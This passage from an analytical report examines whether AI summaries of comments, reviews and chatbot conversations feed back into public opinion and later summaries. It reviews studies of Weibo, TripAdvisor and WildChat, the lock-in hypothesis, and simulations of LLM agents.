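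AI-text detectors are little help with ticked boxes and short survey comments. The open Pangram model, for example, needs at least 50 words. Survey companies can instead check identities or invite people by post, which costs more but doesn't depend on how the answers are written.

Automated accounts can also distort the apparent balance of opinion in comment sections. If 60 residents each post one comment supporting the closure and 40 each post one opposing it, three automated accounts that each post five comments against it reduce the apparent support from 60% to 52%. If they post early, they may also start an information cascade. But a platform that deleted every comment that looked AI-written would also silence real people. Dolezal and colleagues point out that AI can help people who struggle with the language or with writing to take part in public discussion.

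Simulated polls have no respondents. A researcher asks a language model to answer as a 40-year-old shopkeeper, then as a retired teacher, and so on, and adds up the answers. The results can come close to real surveys, as described earlier, and are useful for testing the wording of a questionnaire. But simulating more people doesn't add information about the public. If the model implies 60% support when the true figure is 55%, then 1,000 simulated answers give 60% with a margin of error of about 3 points, and 100,000 reduce the margin to 0.3 points. The larger poll looks much more precise, but it is still off by 5 points. The simulated answers also won't reflect a serious accident on the diversion route last week unless somebody puts it in the prompt.

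Asking a few hundred real residents the same question would expose an error that large. Without such a check, a simulated poll should be clearly labeled as simulated, or an answer engine might retrieve it as evidence of what people think.

### How much independent opinion is left

The share of text written by AI is only a partial guide to how much independent opinion remains. The number of people who formed their views separately matters more.

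Comments can reveal much less about public opinion when some of them are not independent. If the public is evenly divided, the split in 100 independent comments typically differs from the public's by 5 points. If 20 of those comments instead come from one model and all take the same side, chosen at random, the typical error rises to 11 points, and the 100 comments are only as informative as about 21 independent ones. If the 20 comments came from 20 residents who used the model to tidy up their writing, the error would still be 5 points. An AI-text detector would flag the same number of comments in both cases.

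A consistent lean in AI-written pages can instead reverse the apparent majority. Suppose 55% of human-written pages and 30% of AI-written pages support the closure, and the rest oppose it. An answer engine that gave every source equal weight would report 51% support if 16% of its sources were AI-written, the average in the citation study. If 28% were AI-written, about the figure for Copilot, it would report 48% support.

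The measurements suggest that people still write most of the text in large newspapers, on government sites and on the most heavily linked parts of the web. AI may be involved in a third to a half of new pages on small websites. We have no comparable 2026 estimate for the comments, reviews and posts that go into most digests, and the Reddit figure is too old and too close to the detector's error rate to serve as one.

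A newspaper could get a better answer for its own comment section by contacting a random sample of commenters. It could confirm that each is a real person, ask whether they used AI to write the comment or form the opinion, and check whether they had read the digest before posting.

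## Has the whole loop been observed in real use?

Nobody seems to have observed the whole loop with real people. To do so, researchers would have to show that a summary changed what people later thought or wrote, compared with what they would have without it, and that this change altered a later summary. In the high street example, the first digest would have to raise support among later commenters, and the second digest would have to report more support as a result.

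Field studies have measured how summaries differ from their sources and, with mixed results, how people write afterwards, but not whether those changes in writing carry into a later summary. A change in opinion doesn't automatically change the next summary. A digest with the line "most readers welcome the closure" at 60% support will probably have the same line at 62%.

### Positive summaries on Weibo

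*Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content* (2026) covers more of the loop than the other studies of live platforms in this report. In 2024 Weibo, a large Chinese social network, began adding AI summaries to some trending hashtags. The researchers collected 2,421 hashtags with summaries from November 2024, 644,485 posts under those hashtags, and the 22,172 posts that Weibo's software had used to write the summaries. A language model scored the sentiment of each text, typically from −2 (negative) to 2 (positive).

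The average score was 0.39 for all posts, 0.45 for the posts the software selected and 1.04 for the summaries. Selecting posts therefore added 0.06 points, and writing the summaries added 0.59. The researchers noticed that the software tended to pick posts by verified institutions and people with many followers, which may explain the 0.06-point increase. They also point to the Chinese government's long campaign for "positive energy" online, so the size of the bias may differ in other countries.

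The evidence for biased selection is weaker than it looks. The main test found a significant difference between the selected posts and all posts in 1,939 of the 2,421 hashtags. But it treated the score of the selected posts as exact, even though that score came from only about nine posts per hashtag. In a hashtag with an average number of posts, nine chosen at random would also differ "significantly" from the full set roughly 70% of the time. The gap of 0.59 between the selected posts and the summaries is much harder to explain by chance.

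The researchers used a difference-in-differences design to test whether the summaries affected later posts. They measured how average sentiment changed after summarised hashtags last appeared on Weibo's list of popular searches, then subtracted the change for hashtags without a summary. This removes any shift that affected both groups equally. They analysed positive and negative summaries separately because their effects could otherwise cancel out.

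| Hashtags | Change in average sentiment | Estimated effect of the summary | Smallest effect the study would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No summary | +0.003 | | |
| Positive summary | −0.038 | −0.041 | 0.115 |
| Negative summary | +0.016 | +0.013 | 0.165 |

Neither effect is statistically significant. The last column, calculated from the published standard errors, shows how large an effect the study could easily have missed. Summaries were on average 0.65 points more positive than the posts, so the study could reliably detect a shift only if later posts moved about 18% of the way towards the summaries. If one poster in 20 opened the summary and moved a quarter of the way towards it, average sentiment would rise by only 0.008 points.

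Such low readership is plausible because users had to scroll down to a folded summary and click to read it in full, and the feature was then available only in the mobile app. Weibo has since given the feature its own tab on the website.

The result is still evidence against large effects. The 95% confidence interval for positive summaries runs from −0.12 to 0.04, so at face value later posts moved at most about 6% of the way towards the summary. The experiments on readers suggested that a whole audience would move roughly 2.5% to 25% of the way per round, if the step size is ½. Weibo in late 2024 would be near the bottom of that range.

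Two features of the design could have hidden a somewhat larger effect. The researchers counted posts from the day a hashtag last trended as coming before the summary, although Weibo usually added the summary on the day a hashtag trended. They also sorted hashtags by the tone of their summaries, and an unusually cheerful discussion tends to become less cheerful on its own. Matching hashtags on type, popularity and other features gave almost the same estimates, but wouldn't necessarily remove either problem.

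Sentiment is also a poor measure of opinion. For example, "Wonderful news, the council has dropped the closure" is a positive post from someone who opposed the closure. The study therefore measured the tone of the discussion rather than opinion at three of the four links. It did not test whether later posts changed a later summary.

### Reviews written under a summary

Review sites show summaries more prominently, and researchers have found that summaries there affect what people write. TripAdvisor began putting AI summaries at the top of some hotels' review pages in November 2023, while Expedia had none. *The Effect of Review Summary* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared reviews of the same 619 hotels on both sites in the three months before and after the launch. A change at a hotel, such as a renovation, should have affected its reviews on both sites.

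The number of TripAdvisor reviews fell by 18% relative to Expedia. The average rating rose by 0.056 stars, and reviews became about 4% shorter, though the evidence for the change in length is weak. New reviews were also slightly closer to the summary in topic, tone and readability. The researchers attribute this to imitation by inexperienced reviewers, but topic similarity increased almost as much for experienced reviewers (0.005) as for inexperienced ones (0.006).

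Much of the rise in ratings may have come from unhappy guests not posting reviews. The share of strongly negative reviews fell by 1.2 percentage points. If those were one-star reviews and the rest averaged 4.3 stars, the fall alone would raise the average by about 0.04 stars, or 70% of the observed increase. A later summary would look more favourable even though nobody's opinion of the hotel had improved.

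But guests may also have had better stays. In *"Word-of-AI" and Matching Quality* (2025), the same researchers argue that summaries helped travellers choose hotels that suited them, which reduced disappointment with rooms, noise and service. In that case, the higher ratings are accurate, and so is a summary that reports them. This explanation doesn't apply to a dispute over a street, because residents can't use the digest to choose a different street.

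Results from other sites differ. Sun and Tong (2026), in *Amplifying or Muting?*, studied women's sweaters on Amazon and found that summaries increased the number of later reviews but had no significant effect on ratings. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Summaries and Online Review Contributions*, studied two Chinese travel sites and found that reviewers made their reviews different from the summary. When the summary covered only text, more reviewers added pictures, and those who wrote only text included more new content. When it covered both text and pictures, more reviewers wrote only text, and the pictures others posted were more novel.

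The effect on the loop depends on whether reviewers imitate a summary or avoid repeating it. If a summary says everyone loves the location, a reviewer who also praises it makes the next summary more one-sided, while one who thinks it needs no more praise and describes the broken lift adds information the summary lacked. Earlier studies also disagree. The Weibo study cites one by Alavi and Nozari in which later reviews covered a narrower range of topics, and one by Su and colleagues in which they became richer.

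*Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) compared TripAdvisor's summaries of 905 US hotels to 96,630 reviews, using VADER, a program that scores sentiment from −1 to 1. The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71, and the gap was larger for hotels with lower ratings or fewer reviews. Some of this gap probably comes from VADER's method, which adds up the scores of individual words and rescales the total to fit between −1 and 1. A fair summary of mostly good reviews can score near 1, while a few angry reviews pull down the reviews' average.

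Comparing the two TripAdvisor studies gives a hint of the last link. Cheng and colleagues reported an average summary score of 0.87 soon after the launch, and Quan and Shen reported 0.94 two years later. A loop in which summaries discourage complaints would produce such a rise, but so would a different selection of hotels or a new model at TripAdvisor, and nobody has tracked the same hotels over both periods. The effect within one hotel would also be tiny. The early summaries drew on about 65 reviews each, so a fall of 1.2 percentage points in the share of strongly negative reviews would remove less than one such review.

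Reviews that echo an AI summary might influence the next summary more than their number suggests, because their wording is similar. Zhai and Ching (2026), in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, argue that Amazon's summaries pick out themes that many reviews share, and that fake reviews gain extra weight because they resemble one another. Genuine reviews that repeat phrases from a summary would also resemble one another, so if Zhai and Ching are right, the next summary could give them extra weight too. Their evidence, however, covers only fake reviews.

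### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) tried to study the whole loop between chatbots and their users, including training. They propose that chatbots learn people's beliefs, repeat them with added authority and then learn the strengthened versions, until a population settles on a false belief that new evidence can hardly shift.

Their mathematical model has n people and one AI system, all estimating the same unknown quantity. In each round, everyone gets a new, noisy measurement. People also receive the AI's estimate and its confidence, and the AI receives theirs. Confidence is the precision of an estimate, or 1 divided by its variance. The AI discounts each person's confidence by a factor u, and each person discounts the AI's by a factor v. The AI and the people then add the discounted confidence to their own, which is correct under Bayes'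 rule if the two sources are independent.

The sources are not independent, because part of the AI's confidence came from the people now listening to it. A belief that goes from people to the AI and back returns with its confidence multiplied by n × u × v. If this product is 1.1, a belief that has made 100 round trips counts for about 14,000 times as much as it did at first. New measurements arrive at a steady rate and can't keep up. Qiu and colleagues prove the following condition:

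n × u × v > 1: nobody's estimate ever settles on the truth

If the product is 1 or less, everyone's estimate does. With 100 people, discounts of 0.1 in each direction put the group exactly at the threshold, so lock-in doesn't require much trust.

This seems to contradict Molavi and Jadbabaie's earlier result that a steady supply of evidence leads everyone to the truth. But people in their model average one another's beliefs, so the weights always add up to 1. Here people add confidence together, and the total has no such limit. A digest that treats 1,000 comments as the view of one typical commenter would set u at 1/n. The product is then v, and lock-in occurs only if people trust the digest more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues make the related point that people usually trust each member of a large group less than each of a few friends.

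The team then simulated the loop with language models. One hundred copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, each received an opinion from a Reddit debate forum on topics such as population decline. Another copy read all 100 opinions and wrote a combined statement, which the 100 copies read before revising their opinions. Over 200 rounds, opinions on each of the four topics clustered near one end of the scale, at around 0.1 or 0.9. An averaging model would have brought them together near the starting average.

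This simulation contains all four links, but much of the agents' deference came from their instructions. They treated the authority as an expert, the researchers told them how far to trust it, and they received no outside evidence. The simulation shows that this kind of loop can reach an extreme when nearly all the conditions favour it.

### What changed in people's messages to ChatGPT

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in each conversation and arranged them in a tree, with broad subjects at the top and specific ideas at the ends. The main analysis used only the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

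Their measure of diversity asks how far up the tree one must go to find a branch containing two randomly chosen concepts:

diversity = 1 − log(average of T/B) / log T

T is the number of concepts in the tree, and B is the number in the smallest branch that contains both concepts in a pair. Diversity ranges from 0 for identical concepts to 1 for unrelated ones. If the tree has a million concepts and every pair shares a branch of 1,000, diversity is 0.5.

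If the loop narrows people's ideas, diversity should start to fall faster when a newly trained model replaces an old one. Qiu and colleagues looked for a sudden change in the trend's slope on the three dates when the website switched versions. On the main measure, the slope turned downwards each time. Results on other measures were broadly similar for two of the versions but inconclusive for the third, GPT-3.5-turbo-0125.

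The longer trends are less consistent. Over the whole period, the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The researchers suggest that people may also learn to use chatbots for a wider range of purposes, which would work against the loop.

A changing user base could produce the same pattern if each new version attracted people with narrower interests. To test this, the researchers followed the most active 1% of users, about 1,700 people, and compared each person with themselves before and after the switches, allowing for time, language and other factors. All six measures of diversity fell, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and the fall in the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). The six measures come from the same messages, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six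 separate studies would be. The results count against the changing user base as the full explanation, at least for heavy users.

Changes in what people use the model for are harder to rule out. The same person might brainstorm with one version and use the next to finish a long story about a religious order. Restricting the analysis to moral and political concepts removes most programming questions, but the story would still count as a loss of diversity. The new version may also give fuller answers that prompt follow-up questions on the same subject. Either change could begin on the day of the switch and last, as the hypothesis predicts, without affecting anyone's beliefs.

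The loop hypothesis more specifically predicts that the new model learned a narrower set of ideas from people whom earlier models had influenced. WildChat can't be used to test this, because it contains messages and answers but not the text on which OpenAI trained each version. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they don't yet know why the drops occurred. Their evidence concerns how people write to chatbots after a model changes, but it doesn't show whether those messages affect the next model.

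### Borrowed words

People may also use chatbots' language when they talk to each other. Qiu and colleagues cite work by Yakura and colleagues, who found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", became more common in recorded talks after its release. Some speakers may have read from scripts that ChatGPT helped to write, and others may have picked up the words from colleagues who use it. Either way, ChatGPT's style reached listeners who may never have used a chatbot.

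A shift in vocabulary shows that models can influence people, but it doesn't show that people's opinions have changed. As with comments that echo a digest, two residents can both "delve into" the closure in their speeches and still disagree about it. A summary of the two speeches should report one for and one against.

It does distort estimates of how much text AI has written. In the earlier example, "crucial" appeared in 2 of every 1,000 human sentences and 12 of every 1,000 AI sentences. If people pick up the habit and start using the word in 3 of every 1,000 sentences, a collection written entirely by humans will appear to be 10% AI-written.

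### Language models in place of people

Simulations are appealing because they can follow every link in the loop for hundreds of rounds. But their results apply to people only if language models respond to other opinions as people do, and different models respond differently.

In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) placed 100 LLM agents in networks with different degrees of homophily, the tendency of similar agents to be connected. The agents debated the philosophical question of whether a ship remains the same ship after every part has been replaced. Each agent held a position on a seven-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. In each exchange, one agent argued for its position, and another could move a step towards it, move a step away or ignore it.

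When the agents started out evenly split between the two extremes, those running on Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, drifted towards agreeing that it was the same ship unless homophily was complete. Those running on Gemma 3, a small model from Google, hardly moved at any level of homophily. If these agents were used to represent a town's residents, the choice of model would determine whether the residents' simulated opinions changed.

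The researchers then told agents how opinions were distributed among their neighbours, which is close to giving each one a small, accurate digest. Gemma's agents began to change their opinions, mostly when they had many contacts on the other side. With 90% of Llama's agents starting in strong disagreement and 10% in strong agreement, "agree" became the most common position even when agents mostly met others on their own side. Conformity would have preserved the majority view, but Llama's tendency to accept a positive statement seems to have outweighed it.

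Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, gave agents something even closer to a percentage digest. Each agent learned what share of its peers had given the opposite answer to a yes-or-no question, then answered again. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, changed its answer only when more than 70% of peers disagreed, while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini changed its answer when a minority did. If a digest reported 60% in favour of the closure, Gemini agents who opposed it would keep their view, but GPT-4o mini agents who favoured it might switch because 40% disagreed with them. Changing a yes to a no also took a different level of disagreement from changing a no to a yes. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert state that they make no claims about human behaviour.

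These models are small or old by current standards, and newer ones may behave differently. But better reasoning would not by itself make an agent a good substitute for a resident. Developers train chatbots to be helpful and agreeable, and an agent's original opinion is usually a line in its instructions rather than the result of running a shop or commuting every day. Most simulations also require every agent to read the summary and reply. Real people can scroll past it, as many Weibo users probably did, or read it and say nothing.

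Copies of one model also share its quirks, so they don't cancel out as independent errors would. If 100 agents are all slightly more likely to accept "yes" than "no", the whole population shifts toward "yes" and the result looks like social influence. Researchers can partly check for this by reversing the wording of the question and repeating the simulation with several models. A result that holds in both tests would still need to be confirmed in studies of people.

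### An experiment that would close the gap

A large platform could test the whole loop without showing anyone a false summary. It could wait until a thread has 100 comments, then summarize a random 50 of them, stating the percentages for and against and the number of comments used. By chance, the share in favour among those 50 will usually differ from the share among all 100 by about 5 points. Some summaries will therefore lean slightly too far towards "yes" and others towards "no", for reasons unrelated to the topic or the commenters.

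The researchers would first check whether the next 50 comments lean the same way as this chance error. They would then have the software summarize only those comments and check whether the second summary leans that way too. If it does, the first summary has changed the second through the people who read the first.

The number of threads needed depends on how much of the chance error people pass on. The following figures are calculated by assuming that other influences make support in the new comments vary by about 10 points between threads.

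| Share of the error that later comments pick up | Threads needed to detect it 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| 25% | About 500 |
| 10% | About 3,100 |
| 2.5% | About 50,000 |

The first and last rows show the ends of the range suggested by the experiments on readers. A local newspaper could not run this test alone, but Weibo could, since its list of popular searches contained 11,628 hashtags in November 2024.

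The platform should also assign some threads to show no summary, some to show their first summary permanently, and some to refresh the summary after every 50 comments. The software would write summaries for all the threads at the same points, even if they weren't shown. Comparing the refreshed summaries with the permanent ones over several weeks would show whether the effect builds up or fades.

The platform could not tell from comments alone whether people had changed their minds or just stopped posting. It would therefore need to survey a random sample of visitors, including those who never commented, before they saw the thread and again a few days later. It would also need to record who opened the summary and confirm that the commenters were people.

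The slow route through training needs a different test, which only a developer could run. The developer could train two versions of its next model, identical except that only one learned from recent conversations with users. Randomly assigning users to the two versions would remove the changes in users and tasks that complicate the WildChat results. The lock-in hypothesis would gain support if people who used the first version later expressed a narrower range of views than people who used the second, and a model trained on the first group's messages also produced a narrower range.
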